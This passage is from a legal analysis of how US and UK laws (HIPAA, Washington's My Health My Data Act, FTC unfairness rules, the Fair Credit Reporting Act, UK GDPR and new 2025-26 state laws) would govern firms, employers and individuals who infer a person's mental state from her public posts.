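The US medical privacy law, HIPAA, binds healthcare providers, health insurers, the clearing houses that process their claims and contractors that handle data for any of them. If Maya lives in Seattle and tells her psychiatrist that she doesn't see the point of anything, HIPAA covers the psychiatrist's notes. It doesn't bind Reddit, or the firm that copies her posts, if she writes the same words there. A clinic that bought the flag and added it to her medical record would have to protect it there.

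Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to protect health information that HIPAA doesn't cover. Its definition of consumer health data includes mental-health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning. A company needs the person's signed authorisation to sell such data. The state's attorney general can enforce the act, and people can sue under Washington's consumer-protection law. The firm has no authorisation from Maya, so it seems to be in clear breach.

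However, the Act doesn't treat "publicly available information" as personal information. To qualify, information must come from government records or widely distributed media, and the company must reasonably believe that the person lawfully made it available to the public. The firm would argue that Maya's posts meet both conditions and that it is free to draw conclusions from them. Maya could answer that she didn't publish the firm's conclusion, only her own words, and that a small forum isn't widely distributed media. Her reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the question is unsettled.

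California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that, under that state's general privacy law, a company's inference about a person can be personal information even if the facts behind it came from public sources. His conclusion isn't binding in Washington, though a court there might find the reasoning persuasive.

The firm could also claim constitutional free-speech protection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling records of which drugs doctors prescribed, or using them for marketing. A court might see selling conclusions drawn from public posts as even closer to ordinary speech. But Vermont's law singled out drug marketing, while Washington's applies to health data much more generally.

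### What the Federal Trade Commission could do

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. Its cases against BetterHelp and Cerebral relied largely on promises the companies had made to their customers. The firm has promised Maya nothing, so unless it deceived someone else, the FTC would have to show that the sale was unfair.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Maya could hardly avoid an analysis she didn't know about, and the public gains little from the sale. Injury would be harder to show, because under FTC policy emotional harm alone doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair. The agency would have a better case if Maya lost money on the gambling site or lost her job.

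A 2024 FTC case is a partial precedent. The agency accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive inferences, including some about health, that it had drawn from people's phone locations. The company settled, so no court tested the argument. Our firm also has a defence that Gravy Analytics lacked, because people don't publish their phone's location in the way they publish posts.

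Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, could apply to the purchase by Maya's employer. It covers firms that compile information on people's character or way of life for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. The employer would need Maya's written permission to get such a report, and would have to show it to her before using it against her. The firm would have to take reasonable steps to make the report accurate, which would be difficult with a detector that is usually wrong. But an employer that ran a detector itself would avoid these rules, because it wouldn't be buying a report. US disability law might still protect Maya if the employer treated her as mentally ill, though it makes an exception for conditions that are both minor and expected to last six months or less.

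### The United Kingdom

If Maya lives in Leeds, the UK GDPR gives her much the same protection as she would have in Dublin, including Article 9 and its exception for data made public. UK courts may take account of the Court of Justice's 2022 ruling but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. The UK regulator's guidance also generally treats a deliberate inference about someone's health as sensitive data. The regulator concluded that Samaritans Radar probably broke the earlier law even though it searched only public tweets, which is encouraging for Maya.

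The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps health data on the list of sensitive categories and lets ministers add new ones. It relaxes the rules on fully automated decisions but keeps stricter conditions for those based on sensitive data, so companies have more to gain from arguing that a mood isn't health data. The Act's definition of scientific research includes commercial work that can reasonably be described as scientific.

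Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 also supports the safeguards on research data by making it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of whoever de-identified it. Someone who identified the person behind a TalkLife timeline could face prosecution as well as the loss of their licence. The offence wouldn't apply to our firm, because it started with Maya's public account.

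### Laws of 2025 and 2026 on inferred mental states

Illinois has one of the few laws that mention this kind of inference directly. Since August 2025, licensed therapists there may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states" during therapy. This could prevent therapists from using it to follow a patient's mood between appointments, as the organisers of the shared tasks hope they will. The law doesn't stop a data broker from analysing the same patient's posts, because a broker isn't a therapist. This odd result may be because lawmakers were worried about chatbots replacing therapists.

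Other new laws require companies to look for distress. New York (since November 2025) and California (since January 2026) require operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. To respond, an operator has to detect these thoughts, at least when they are explicit. The laws apply to conversations with a chatbot, not to social media posts.

Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, comes closest to banning the firm's business. It prohibits selling sensitive data, even with the person's consent, and this includes data that a company uses to identify someone's mental health status. But it too exempts publicly available information, so the firm could make the same argument as in Washington. New York's legislature passed a health-privacy bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it that December.

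### Private individuals, and who could enforce the rules

Unlike the firm, Sam is probably not subject to the GDPR if he pastes Maya's posts into a chatbot to find out when she was at her lowest, because the law exempts purely personal or household activities. He would lose that exemption if he published the result for anyone to read. Laws against stalking and harassment could apply if he used what he learned to pursue her, but the analysis alone would rarely be enough, because those laws generally depend on how he behaves towards her.

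| Who uses the flag | Main rules | Who could enforce them | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm selling it in the EU | GDPR | Data-protection regulators; Maya in court | Whether a low mood is health data, and whether public posts make the inference public |
| Firm selling it in the UK | UK GDPR | The UK regulator; Maya in court | The same points, and how far UK courts will follow EU rulings |
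| Firm selling it in the US | FTC Act; state laws such as Washington's | FTC; state attorneys general; Maya herself in Washington | Whether the exemption for public information covers inferences, and whether the sale causes substantial injury |
| Employer in the EU | GDPR; AI Act rules on high-risk systems from December 2027 | Data-protection and AI regulators; Maya in court under the GDPR | Whether a low mood is health data |
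| Employer in the US | Fair Credit Reporting Act if it buys a report; disability law | Federal agencies; Maya in court | Whether a short-lived low mood gets any protection under disability law |
| Ex-partner acting privately | Stalking and harassment laws | Police and courts | Whether secret analysis could ever be enough without contact or threats |
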